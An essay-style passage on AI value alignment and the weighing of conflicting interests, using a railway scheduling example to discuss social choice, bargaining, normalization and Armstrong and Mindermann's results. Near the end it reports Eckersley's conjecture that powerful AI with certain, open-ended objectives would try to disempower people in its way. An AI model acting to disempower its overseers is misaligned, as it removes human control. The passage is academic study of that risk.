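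The program is right about what Ella wants. Its mistake, if it makes one, is to treat the strength of her desire as a measure of what her sleep is worth. In the earlier case, the program was wrong about what Ben wanted. It inferred that he didn't mind noise because it had no data showing that he couldn't afford to move.

Some of this error is factual, and better data could correct it. Pigou warned in *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics* (1951) that the satisfaction people get from fulfilling a desire isn't always proportional to the strength of the desire. After a month of quiet nights, Ella might find that she values quiet much more than she expected. The program could look for people like her who had moved somewhere quiet, and use their later preferences to predict hers. Gabriel thinks that preferences corrected for missing information would be closer to what people really want, though he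 points out that anyone who makes such a correction is no longer relying only on observed preferences.

The program could also measure sleep and health directly. Gabriel sees much to recommend in aiming at well-being, because most people agree on its core elements, such as health, shelter and education, even if they disagree about the details. If an hour's sleep counts the same for everyone, the generator goes to Ben's end, where it takes away one hour of sleep a night instead of three. But that rule ignores how much each person cares about sleep, and somebody has to decide that it should ignore this.

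Ella may also have adapted completely. She sleeps less than Ben, but she feels fine and doesn't miss the extra hour. A scan of her mind would show nothing wrong. Anyone who still thinks she and her relatives shouldn't have to take the generator must believe she is owed a fair share of quiet whether or not she minds going without it.

Ella's neighbour Frank would also pay only $2 for quiet, but he moved to the street because he loves trains. He would find it patronising if the railway decided that he had lowered his expectations and needed protecting. Records of where the two used to live might help the program tell them apart, but someone would first have to decide that a childhood without quiet is a reason to give a person more than she asks for, and that a love of trains isn't.

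## The view that a fair procedure should set the weights

Under the fourth view, the people who will live with the results decide whether Ella's noisy childhood should count for anything, and whether Frank's love of trains should. A machine can learn what is at stake for each person, such as how badly Ben sleeps and how much trouble the slow bus causes Ana. The people affected then decide how to weigh those stakes, using a procedure they could all accept as fair.

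People who hold this view agree that facts about desires can't supply the missing moral premise. They hope to get it from an agreement, and they don't have to claim that the agreed weights are the true ones. If Ana asks why her journey counts for less than Ben's sleep, the railway can answer that she had as much say as he did. She might accept that answer and still think the weights are wrong, much as people accept the result of an election they lost.

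### Agreement among people who disagree

Gabriel argues that even if we discovered the true moral theory, we couldn't convince everybody of it, because, as the philosopher John Rawls observed, reasonable people keep disagreeing about how to live. Building the theory into powerful machines would impose it on everyone who rejects it. Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all regard as fair, and considers three ways of finding them.

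One approach is to look for principles that people already share, even if for different reasons. Rawls called this an overlapping consensus. Gabriel's main example is human rights. Some people support them because they think life is sacred, others because they see rights as part of a contract between citizens and the state, and others because rights tend to make people better off.

The widely shared principles don't settle much. Nearly everyone accepts a right not to be attacked, but that won't help a railway choose its working hours. A right to good health might help, since it bears on Ben's sleep, but it is a right to be provided with something, and such rights have less support. Gabriel finds the same problem in codes of AI ethics. A survey of 84 codes found that they converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but differed on what those principles meant. Ana and Ben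 could both sign a code that calls for fair schedules while each expecting it to support their side.

Another approach is to ask what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", Rawls's name for a situation where nobody knows their own moral beliefs or place in society. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe, and he is only slightly less sure that they would want it to be open to human control. He suggests more tentatively that they would oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. A strong version of that principle would require AI to do the most for whoever is worst off. An AI system used around the world would then count as aligned only if it benefited the world's poorest people.

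Harsanyi's observer also chooses without knowing who she will be, but she assumes she has an equal chance of being anyone, so she maximises average welfare. Rawls gave his choosers no probabilities and argued that they would protect themselves against the worst position. He meant this reasoning for a society's basic institutions, but if we apply it to the railway's original numbers, it favours day repair, while Harsanyi's favours night repair. The veil stops Ana and Ben from favouring themselves, but the schedule they choose here still depends on how cautious they are.

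Gabriel's remaining approach is to combine people's views by a fair method. A machine could do this continuously by collecting everyone's preferences and adding them up, but he sees serious obstacles. People's preferences are often inconsistent, and Arrow's theorem and related results show that no method of combining rankings can meet a few mild conditions at the same time.

Gabriel is more hopeful about letting people discuss and vote on the principles themselves. A vote can give the principles people's actual endorsement, which an overlapping consensus or an imaginary choice cannot. He thinks machines that make decisions for whole countries may need this kind of legitimacy. People would only need to vote on the basic rules and could delegate the details. The town could decide once how much sleep should count against travel time, and the program could then work out each month's schedule.

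### Claims and roles

In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoffrey Keeling apply this thinking to two popular goals for AI systems: doing what the user intends, and being "helpful, honest and harmless". They argue that both goals give too little guidance when a system affects several parties. The railway's program, for example, can't be harmless to both Ana and Ben. They also think both goals leave out the need to justify a system's behaviour to the people it affects. They instead propose aligning the system with principles that result from a fair process.

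*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) applies this view to personal assistants. It argues that the user, the developer and the rest of society all have claims on how an assistant behaves, and that a fair process of public deliberation should settle how far each claim extends.

*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that starts from Gabriel's idea, uses the philosopher John Broome's theory that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. One way to do this is a lottery with unequal chances. If Ben's claim to quiet is one and a half times as strong as Ana's claim to her train, the railway could give day repair a 60% chance and night repair a 40% chance. A program that always chose the stronger claim would never give Ana her train, even though her claim is two thirds as strong as Ben's.

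The lottery seems fairer than that, especially if one program makes the same kind of decision thousands of times. But the railway can't set the odds until it knows that Ben's claim is one and a half times as strong. So we need the weights before we can apply Broome's theory.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests that we don't need a single way of weighing everybody's preferences. It proposes that each AI system should follow norms that suit its job and that the people it affects have negotiated. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road. A personal assistant should help its user, respect her right to make her own choices, and refuse to hurt other people for her.

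Such norms handle Russell's story of the hungry Harriet rather well. Her robot may cook her dinner without first showing that nobody in Somalia needs it more, but it may not push into queues for her, because a good assistant doesn't do that. Neither case requires anyone to work out how many times more Harriet counts than a stranger.

The proposal has political advantages too. No company has much incentive to build a machine that serves all of humanity impartially, and such a machine would concentrate enormous power. Companies and users who mostly pursue their own interests could still benefit from agreeing on limits. They would probably find it easier to agree on what a machine mustn't do than to rank every possible outcome. If they can't agree, they can often use separate systems, or a machine could follow the norms they would have agreed on if they had negotiated.

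*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* acknowledges that disagreement is more dangerous when one party's system does serious harm to others. Ana and Ben are in roughly this position, because they share one track and can't each have their own schedule. To write a norm for railway schedulers, people would have to decide when night work is acceptable, which requires weighing sleep against travel.

The proposal also draws on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who thought that principles should be ones nobody could reasonably reject. A natural way to judge whether Ben's rejection of night repair is reasonable is to compare his complaint with Ana's complaint about day repair. In the original numbers, he loses 4 from night repair and she loses 6 from day repair, so her complaint is stronger. In his smaller units, he loses 12, which makes his complaint look stronger. Complaints needn't be about utility,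 and Ben could point to a broken promise instead. But comparing complaints about how much each person loses still requires a common scale.

### Putting it to a vote

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that AI developers should learn from social choice theory, the study of how groups can combine their members' views. Developers already combine many people's judgements when they train a model, usually without choosing a rule for doing so. Conitzer and colleagues want them to choose one openly, and expect fairer results, fewer overlooked problems and wider acceptance. Russell is a co-author, although he has elsewhere favoured adding up utilities.

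Proponents of this view suggest several procedures. In one, a jury ranks a model's possible answers, and an explicit voting rule combines the rankings before training. In another, a program learns to predict how different kinds of people would rate an answer, then simulates a vote among a representative sample of them. The railway could use the second method to simulate a vote of the town every month without surveying residents each time.

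The railway would still have to pick a voting rule. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options:

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives an option two points for each first-place vote and one for each second-place vote. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first-place votes, and transfers its six votes to those voters' second choices. A then beats B by 12 to 11.

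Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. A majority prefers A to B by 12 to 11, B to C by 13 to 10, and C to A by 15 to 8. These majorities form a cycle, so the rule drops the narrowest one, and B wins. The same ballots therefore elect A, B or C, depending on the rule.

All three rules treat voters alike, so two people could swap ballots without changing the result. But like any simple vote, they ignore how much each voter has at stake. Conitzer and colleagues suggest we might sometimes want to give some people's votes more weight, perhaps because they have more experience. They leave open whether democratic norms should apply to AI in the same way as to elections.

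### Bargaining over the schedule

Ana and Ben might prefer to negotiate. The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for this in 1950. It starts from the fallback, which is what each person gets without a deal. For each possible deal, we work out how much each person gains over the fallback, multiply the gains, and choose the deal with the largest product. This is the Nash rule that Carla might have been using, with the fallback as zero utility.

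Suppose that without a deal the railway puts off the repairs and runs its trains slowly. It has three plans, and has to use one of them for the whole job:

| Plan | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Sum | Product | Sum if Ben's numbers double | Product if Ben's numbers double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 18 |
| Y | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 12 | 32 |
| Z | 1 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 17 | 16 |

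Plan X has the highest sum. If we halve the unit in which we measure Ben's utility, his numbers double and Z has the highest sum. Y has the highest product in both cases, because doubling Ben's numbers doubles every plan's product and so doesn't change their ranking.

Whether the product rises or falls depends on the proportional changes in Ana's and Ben's gains. If the railway switches from X to Y, Ben's gain quadruples while Ana's falls by a little more than half, so the product rises. If it switches from Y to Z, Ben's gain doubles but Ana's falls by three quarters, so the product falls. We can make both comparisons without knowing how one unit of Ana's utility compares with one of Ben's.

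Nash proved that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions. Under it, the parties never pass up a deal that would be better for both of them, and people in identical positions get identical gains. The units used to measure each person's gains don't affect the outcome, and neither does removing an option that the parties wouldn't have chosen. His proof assumes that the parties can agree to gamble between deals, or in practice to take turns. If the railway could use X half the time and Z the other half, Ana would gain 5 on average and Ben 4.5, so both would prefer that to Y.

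This rule avoids comparing Ana's utility with Ben's, but it can put her at a disadvantage for having a worse fallback. Suppose that Ana will lose her job if the trains run slowly, which makes her fallback 8 units worse. Her life under each plan is the same as before, but her gains over the fallback are now 17, 12 and 9. The products are 17 for X, 48 for Y and 72 for Z. The rule picks Z, the worst of the three plans for her, because she now has more to lose without a deal. The sum still favours X, since the change adds 8 to every total.

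This may be a realistic prediction, because people who would lose a lot by walking away often get worse deals, but it is hard to defend as a way to decide how much Ana's interests should count. The Nash rule avoids comparing units by relying on the fallback, so how much each person's interests count depends on that fallback. A program could learn that Ana would lose her job and how bad that would be for her, but it couldn't learn from her behaviour whether the threat of losing it should affect which train she gets.

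*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* accepts that bargaining may need to begin from a fair position, and notes that some philosophers think fairness requires more than mutual benefit. One response is to rely less on bargaining power. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin discuss a theory that people make moral judgements by using mental shortcuts to estimate what everyone concerned would agree to. They suggest that a version based on impartial deliberation could help find principles for AI. An impartial judge could ignore Ana's desperation or count it in her favour, but would need a reason to choose one over the other.

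### What happened when the public wrote the rules

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a written list of principles that it calls a constitution. It described its first list as fairly ad hoc. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to see what would happen if the public wrote the list instead. Conitzer and colleagues cite this trial, called Collective Constitutional AI, as a more principled approach.

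About 1,000 American adults used an online platform called Polis to vote on short statements about how an AI system should behave, and they could add their own. This produced more than 1,100 statements and 38,000 votes. The software sorted participants into two groups with different patterns of opinion, and the organisers kept the statements that had strong support in both. After merging duplicates and rewording the statements as principles, they found that about half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's constitution. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities.

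Anthropic then trained one model on the public's principles and a comparable one on its own. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people rated them as similarly helpful and harmless. On a test of whether models rely on stereotypes, the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias in all nine areas, which included age, race and disability.

So ordinary people can write principles that produce a working model, perhaps a slightly better one. But the trial didn't settle whose interests should come first when they conflict. One statement said that AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, and another put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The organisers left both out because the two groups disagreed about them. A method that keeps only what both sides accept will tend to drop the statements that set the weights.

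In a related effort in 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge how its models should behave, and compared their answers with its own written rules. The participants mostly agreed with the rules, and OpenAI changed some of the wording where they didn't. The company decided which changes to make, so this was closer to a consultation than a vote.

Even a list of principles that everyone accepts leaves much undecided. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that a constitution comes from combining people's views about principles, and that somebody then has to use discretion when the principles conflict. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) examines this discretion in two sets of human judgements that developers use for training. When annotators choose the better of two answers, they implicitly rank some principles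 above others. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues more generally that no list of principles determines how to apply it to a particular case.

If the town adopts the principles "protect people's sleep" and "get people to work on time", the program will still have to choose between Ana and Ben. The town could instead vote directly on the weights, or on a large sample of disputes, but its members would then face the disagreement that Anthropic's method filtered out.

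### Who chooses the procedure, and who takes part

Choosing a procedure is also a moral choice. Ana and Ben can dispute whether to vote or bargain, which voting rule to use, and who gets a vote. Night repair will probably win if the railway polls its passengers, and day repair if it polls the people who live beside the track. Voting on which group to poll would start the same regress as voting on how much each moral judge should count. Gabriel recognizes this risk but replies that people can still compare the proposals through public discussion and build support for the better ones, although no perfect system exists.

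A stronger reply is that people often accept a procedure before they agree on anything else. Two children who both want the bigger slice of cake may agree that one should cut and the other choose, without having a theory of fairness. If Ana and Ben both happen to accept a poll of everyone within a mile of the line, the regress stops there. But if they disagree about the procedure, this view gives the railway no way to decide whom to follow.

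In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov (2025) doubt that crowdsourcing, RLHF and constitutional AI meet even this standard where reasonable people disagree about morality. They argue that in such cases these methods provide neither enough reason to think that a system's answers are right nor political legitimacy for imposing them.

Some of the people affected can't take part. Ben's baby can't vote, and neither can the family who will buy his house next year. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that dedicated representatives could speak for small children and animals. This is better than ignoring them, but a representative would still have to judge how much the baby's sleep matters, and someone would have to decide how many votes the representative gets.

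Others could take part, but nobody asks them. Gabriel reports that Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America had little part in writing codes of AI ethics, and that companies wrote more of them than any other kind of body. Anthropic's trial included only Americans, although people elsewhere also use its models. More money and effort could fix much of this, but the organisers would still have to choose between one vote per person and one vote per country. People in small countries would have much more influence with one vote per country.

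### When a fair vote wrongs somebody

Suppose the town agrees to decide the timing of each repair by majority vote. Few people live on Ben's street, so night repair wins every time, and he sleeps badly for years. Each vote was fair in the sense that everyone had an equal say, but the result still seems unjust.

Gabriel points out that people in the past accepted terrible injustices, that we are probably making mistakes of our own, and that we shouldn't tie AI too closely to today's morality. In a 2022 essay on justice, he adds that some AI systems must support citizens' rights and produce fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst off, as well as being open to public justification.

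A limit of ten noisy nights a month would protect Ben. The town might vote for it if no one yet knew which street the next repairs would affect. But the town could also vote it down. Anyone who thinks the railway should respect the limit even then must believe that Ben has a claim that doesn't depend on the procedure.

Most people probably believe this about serious wrongs. Few would accept slavery because a well-run assembly had approved it. The most plausible version of the view therefore combines a vote with limits that the vote can't override. Within those limits, it is reasonable to let a fair procedure settle questions on which thoughtful people might differ, such as whether Ben's sleep should count 1.2 or 1.6 times as much as Ana's journey. Anyone who wants the limits has to defend them with a moral argument, because the vote can't justify them.

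### Keeping the machine unsure

Sometimes no rule satisfies everything people care about. Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist, thought that a machine in this position shouldn't pretend to have a settled objective. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, starts from results by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about choices that affect how many people will exist. Suppose a planner is comparing four possible futures for a region:

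1. A thousand people have excellent lives, each with a well-being of 100.
2. Those thousand people have 101 each, and another million people have lives barely worth living, at 1 each.
3. All 1,001,000 people have 2 each.
4. All 1,001,000 people have 3 each.

The fourth future seems better than the third, because everyone is better off. The third seems at least as good as the second, because it is equal and the total is higher. The second seems at least as good as the first, because the original thousand gain and the extra people have lives worth living. Yet many people think the first is at least as good as the fourth, because no number of barely worthwhile lives can outweigh a smaller number of excellent ones. These four judgements form a circle, so no consistent ranking can satisfy them all.

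Eckersley argued that learning from people doesn't remove the problem, because their own judgements form the same cycle. A machine that turns those judgements into a single consistent ranking has to violate at least one of them. We could decide which one to give up, as many philosophers have, but he thought it irresponsible to build that choice into a machine while people disagree so much about it.

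He proposed two ways to make the machine uncertain. One is to let it treat some options as incomparable. It must then leave at least two of the four comparisons open, because any three settle the fourth. The other is to give it a probability for each comparison, such as 70% that one future is better than another. Every consistent ranking contradicts at least one of the four judgements, so their probabilities of being contradicted must add up to at least 100%. At least one judgement therefore has at least a 25% chance of being contradicted. In general, for a circle of n + 1 judgements, at least one has a chance of 1/(n + 1) or more.

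Eckersley suggests that an uncertain machine could take the option most likely to be best if that option is clearly ahead, and otherwise ask a person. If the required lead were 20 percentage points, the railway's program would choose night repair if it had a 70% chance of being better than day repair, but would ask if the chance were only 55%. Eckersley admits that none of the ways to handle a close call is ideal. Doing nothing isn't neutral when the track needs repair, and if the program asks a person, the railway has to decide whether to consult Carla, the passengers or the whole town.

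Arrhenius's circle depends on comparing populations of different sizes, and the schedule doesn't change how many people live in the town, so the circle doesn't by itself show that the program should be unsure about Ana and Ben. Eckersley expected similar conflicts among other goals, such as freedom, knowledge and fairness, and mathematicians have already found some between different definitions of fairness. In the voting example, a railway that wants to follow the majority on every pair of options also faces such a conflict. The majorities form a circle of three, so it has to accept at least a one in three chance of going against one of them.

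He also had a safety reason for wanting machines to be unsure. He conjectured, without proof, that powerful machines with certain, open-ended objectives would almost always try to disempower anyone who might get in their way, while uncertain ones would try to disempower only people who threatened a wide range of objectives. This is plausible because a machine that might be wrong about how much weight to give Ben has some reason to let him object. But the machine needs to get its starting probabilities from some source, and if they make it 99% sure that commuters matter more, it will hardly ever ask.

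## Does behaviour reveal a common scale?

A program that is unsure how to weigh Ana's interests against Ben's could learn more about how much each of them has at stake, or about how much those stakes ought to count. The stakes look easier to learn because Ana's and Ben's daily choices reveal something about them, but even a complete record of those choices provably wouldn't show how large a unit of Ben's utility is relative to a unit of Ana's.

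Suppose the program replaces every utility u that it has recorded for Ben with ku + c, where k is any positive number and c is any number at all. If a gamble gives him outcomes worth u₁, u₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its new expected utility is

p₁(ku₁ + c) + p₂(ku₂ + c) + … = k(p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …) + c

because the probabilities add up to 1. Whichever of two gambles had the higher expected utility before still has it now, so Ben makes the same choices. The sum of his utility and Ana's can change, though. In the original numbers, night repair gains Ana 6 and costs Ben 4, so after the replacement it changes the total by 6 − 4k. The constant c has dropped out, but day repair wins as soon as k is above 1.5. Nothing Ben chooses, among any options whatever, tells an observer whether k is 1 or 2.

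Russell illustrates this with lollipops and pinpricks. Alice might value a lollipop at +1 and a pinprick at −1, or at +1,000 and −1,000. Either way, she will give up as much as one lollipop to avoid one pinprick. Suppose Bob's values are +1 and −1, and a machine can get Alice a lollipop only by letting Bob suffer two pinpricks. The total falls by 1 if Alice feels things as Bob does, and rises by 998 if she feels them a thousand times as strongly. Russell adds that an automaton with no feelings at all might behave exactly as Alice does.

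The economist William Stanley Jevons made the same point in 1871, concluding that "every mind is thus inscrutable to every other mind". For all we know, he wrote, one mind is a thousand times as susceptible to feeling as another, and we could never discover it if the difference held "in a like ratio in all directions". Such a uniform difference is the multiplication by k. An observer would notice if Alice felt only pinpricks more keenly, because she would give up more lollipops to avoid one, but if she felt everything more keenly, her trade-offs would stay the same.

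Levy and Peart (2016) quote a longer version of the passage, in which Jevons added that he wouldn't need to compare people's feelings even if he could. That is reasonable for an economist who wants to explain prices, since what Ana pays for a ticket depends on her own trade-offs. But a railway that wants to maximise the sum of Ana's and Ben's utilities does need to compare them.

### Steadiness and intensity

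Jevons was thinking of people who choose consistently. Real people don't, and their inconsistency might seem to supply the missing information. Someone who slightly prefers a quiet room will often end up in a noisy one, while someone who can't bear noise almost never will. With two options and beta set to 1, the noisy-choice formula turns these frequencies into a size:

utility gap = ln(share of times she picks her favourite / share of times she picks the other)

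Suppose Ana takes the express on 95% of mornings. Her gap is ln(95/5), or about 2.9. When a hotel offers Ben a quiet room and a noisy one at the same price, he picks the quiet one 73% of the time. His gap is ln(73/27), or about 1.0. A program that sets beta to 1 for everyone would infer that the express matters nearly three times as much to Ana as a quiet room does to Ben.

But Ben may choose less consistently than Ana, perhaps because he books hotels on his phone when he is tired. If his beta is a third of hers, the same bookings imply a gap of about 3.0, slightly larger than Ana's. Choices determine only the product of beta and the gap, so in that case the program's results would show Ana with the stronger preference only because she chooses more consistently.

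To compare Ana's beta with Ben's, researchers would need to give them a test choice and know how much its outcome matters to Ana relative to Ben. For example, they could repeatedly offer each person a choice between $10 and $5 and count how often each picks the $5. If Ben picks it more often, he may be less careful, or he may care less about the extra $5. The researchers can tell which only if they assume that the extra $5 matters equally to both, which is the kind of comparison they were hoping to learn.

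One could simply define the common unit by steadiness. The economist Francis Edgeworth proposed something close to this in 1881, when he suggested that the smallest difference in pleasure a person can notice should count the same for everybody. His proposal gives a definite answer, but an odd one, because people who notice finer differences get more weight. If Ana can distinguish 30 grades of train journey between awful and excellent, and Ben can distinguish only 10 grades of sleep, then her journey counts three times as much as his sleep.

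### Giving everyone the same range

The railway might instead decide that everyone's utilities should have the same overall size and rescale them to fit, which is called normalization. This needs no information beyond each person's own utilities, but there are several ways to do it, and they give different results.

Say the railway has three plans, A, B and C. Ana values them at 1, 0.1 and 0, and Ben values them at 0, 1 and 1. The table shows the sum of their utilities for each plan if each person's utilities run from 0 to 1, and if each person's utilities have a lowest value of 0 and add up to 1.

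| Method | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Highest sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a range of 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | B |
| Everyone has a total of 1 | 0.91 + 0 = 0.91 | 0.09 + 0.5 = 0.59 | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | A |

If everyone's scores must add up to the same total, say 100 points, Ben has to split his between B and C because he likes them equally. He gives B only 50, while Ana gives A 91. This penalises people who are happy with several plans. Giving everyone the same range avoids this penalty, but it assumes that the gap between the worst and best plans matters as much to someone who hardly cares about trains as to someone whose job depends on them.

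It also makes the result depend on plans that nobody wants. Suppose the railway adds plan D, which Ana values at 0, as she does C, and Ben values at −1. Ben's utilities now run from −1 to 1, so the program rescales them to 0.5 for A, 1 for B, 1 for C and 0 for D. Ana's stay at 1, 0.1, 0 and 0. The sums are 1.5 for A, 1.1 for B, 1 for C and 0 for D. Plan A now wins, although neither person's view of A, B or C has changed, so an official who wanted A could get it by adding a plan that Ben would hate.

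Setting immediate death at 0 and the happiest possible life at 1, a normalization for which Russell cites the mathematician John Isbell, avoids this fault because the end points stay fixed whatever plans the railway considers. But it would give the people most afraid of dying the least weight in everything else. To place Ben's quiet nights on this scale, the program has to find out what risk of death he would accept to get them. If Ana and Ben would enjoy quiet equally but Ben dreads death much more, he will accept a smaller risk, and his nights will get a smaller number.

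Equal ranges also have a more principled defence. If what matters is satisfying people's preferences, then someone living the life she most prefers has her preferences completely satisfied. Nobody's preferences can be satisfied more than that, so her top score should equal everyone else's. This argument is coherent, and it may be the best account of what it means to compare preference satisfaction between people. But anyone who cares how intensely people feel will reply that two people whose preferences are completely satisfied may feel very different amounts of joy. Ana and Ben would make the same choices whichever account was right.

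### Separating what people want from their mistakes

A single number for noise is a crude model of human irrationality, because people also forget things, misjudge risks and give in to temptation. A better model of these failings might let a program infer what people want, including how much each person cares. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't supply that model.

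They call whatever turns a person's rewards into behaviour her planner. It includes her reasoning, her biases and her blunders. Ben puts in earplugs every night, and here are three explanations:

- He wants quiet and acts sensibly to get it.
- He wants noise, but in every situation he does the opposite of what would get him what he wants.
- He wants nothing, and putting in earplugs is just something he does.

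All three predict the same behaviour, tonight and in any situation an experimenter could devise. The theorem generalises this. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because we can always pick a planner that ignores the rewards and produces the behaviour. More varied experiments, which helped Amin and Singh with a rational agent, don't help here, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what Ben would do in every situation.

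The second and third explanations seem silly, but the usual scientific preference for simplicity doesn't rule them out, and it even favours one of them over the sensible explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann considered this preference, measuring an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. On this measure, the Ben who loves noise and always defeats himself is about as simple as the sensible Ben, since the program only has to put a minus sign in front of his rewards and another in front of his planner. The Ben who wants nothing is simpler still, because his program needs only a list of what he does, whereas a believable account of a human being also has to separate his wants from his biases.

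This part of the argument is less rigorous than the theorem. A program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the right explanation was a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore claim only that the result holds for reasonable languages, and nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

Drawing on an earlier result about corrupted rewards, Armstrong and Mindermann show that if an agent knows nothing about a person's planner, then whatever the agent does, its loss would be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour. To do better, the agent needs what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about a person's rewards or planner that nobody can deduce from observing her. They describe the result as an instance of Hume's gap between is and ought.

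The comparison with Hume is a little loose. "Ben dislikes noise" is a claim about Ben, and someone could accept it while denying that anyone ought to do anything for him. Nobody seriously believes that Ben loves noise, and a program could also infer his dislike correctly by making ordinary assumptions about people. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people judge one another to be irrational and often agree in these judgements, so they must share some of the assumptions that the data don't supply.

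Shared assumptions help much less in inferring how strongly Ben dislikes the noise. Suppose thicker curtains would block most of it and take one evening to hang, but Ben puts off hanging them for ten weeks. Both a program that assumes he does worthwhile jobs promptly and one that allows for procrastination would infer that he prefers quiet. But the first would also infer that ten weeks of noise bothered him less than one evening of work, while the second would infer very little from the delay. As Armstrong and Mindermann report, researchers have built models that infer a few such biases together with a person's preferences, but each model covers only the biases its designers thought to include.

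Like Amin and Singh, Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about a machine that serves one person, and they see no problem in not knowing the scale of that person's reward function. If the machine serves two people, we still have to find k, the relative scale of their reward functions, even after solving the problem of irrationality for each of them.

### What a common unit makes possible

The American economist Kenneth Arrow was as firm as Jevons. In his 1951 book, which founded modern social choice theory, he held that comparisons of utility between people have no meaning. The theorem he proved there shows how much a society gives up by doing without such comparisons.

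A special case with Ana and Ben illustrates the idea. If comparisons between people have no meaning, the program can rescale Ana's gain of 6 and Ben's loss of 4 into a gain and a loss of any size. It can use only the fact that Ana prefers one plan and Ben prefers the other. Suppose it ranks each pair of plans using only people's preferences between those two, and treats both people and all plans alike. Whenever Ana and Ben disagree about a pair, it must declare a tie because it has no basis for favouring either person.

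Now suppose there are three plans, X, Y and Z. Ana ranks them X, Y, Z, and Ben ranks them Z, X, Y. They disagree about X and Z and about Y and Z, so both pairs tie. A consistent ranking would then have X and Y tie too, but Ana and Ben both prefer X to Y, and any sensible rule should follow them when they agree. So no rule can treat such disagreements as ties, rank the plans consistently, and follow Ana and Ben when they agree.

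Arrow's theorem is more general because it doesn't assume equal treatment. It applies to any finite society of at least two people ranking at least three options. Suppose a rule produces a consistent ranking whatever people's preferences are, follows those preferences when everyone agrees, and ranks each pair of options only by people's preferences on that pair. Then there is one person whose strict preferences always prevail over everyone else's. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that measuring each person's utilities more finely, by the gambles she would accept, doesn't remove the problem if nobody can compare those utilities between people.

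Comparisons do remove it. If Ana values X, Y and Z at 5, 4 and 0, and Ben values them at 2, 0 and 3 in the same unit, the sums are 7, 4 and 3. The ties are gone, and the program can rank X first, as it should. Suppose we can compare the size of one person's gain with another's loss, but can't tell which of them is better off. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (1977) that a rule that meets Arrow's other requirements and treats people alike must then rank options by the sum of utilities. Harsanyi's theorem also leads to the sum, but it relies on how a society ranks gambles.

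We might also be able to tell that Ben is worse off under night repair than Ana is under day repair, without knowing the size of any gain. This is enough for a rule that favours whoever is worst off, but not for one that adds up gains. Arrow later discussed judgements of this kind, in which someone imagines being one person in one situation and another person in another. Nash bargaining needs no comparisons between people because it ranks deals partly by how they compare with the fallback, which breaks Arrow's requirement about pairs.

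A common unit would turn a problem with no acceptable solution into one with a definite answer, provided the rule for weighing interests also treats people alike. The weights are equal because of that condition, which is a moral one.

### Priors and yardsticks

Russell calls himself "far less pessimistic than Jevons and Arrow". He would have a machine start with broad prior beliefs about everyone's scale and narrow them by observation, perhaps with help from neuroscience.

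Even a rough idea of the scale would settle many cases. In Sen's example of Nero burning Rome, we can be confident that the other Romans lost more than Nero gained, even without an exact rate of exchange between his pleasure and their suffering. If nobody's unit is more than three times as large as anyone else's, and a plan gains Ana 30 and costs Ben 4, then his loss is at most 12 of her units and the plan raises the total. The railway's actual dispute is closer, at 6 against 4, so knowing the scale to within a factor of three would not settle it.

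Observing Ben's choices can narrow a prior over k only if different values of k predict different choices. But k = ¼ and k = 4 predict the same choices if the program adjusts his beta to match, so his choices don't change the odds between those values unless the program already has independent information about his beta.

A broad prior is not neutral in the meantime either, because the decision can depend on whose units the program uses. Suppose the program assigns equal probability to Ben's unit being a quarter of Ana's, the same size, or four times as large. The average of ¼, 1 and 4 is 1.75, so Ben's loss of 4 has an expected size of 7 in Ana's units. This is more than her gain of 6, so the crews work by day. If the program measures everything in Ben's units instead, Ana's unit is equally likely to be four times his, the same size, or a quarter of it. Her gain of 6 then has an expected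 size of 10.5, which is more than his loss of 4, so the crews work at night.

The program can avoid the contradiction by measuring both people against a separate yardstick and giving each of them the same prior on it, but somebody has to choose the yardstick. Russell suggests time, since everyone has roughly the same amount, and proposes comparing lollipops and pinpricks with five extra minutes in an airport departure lounge.

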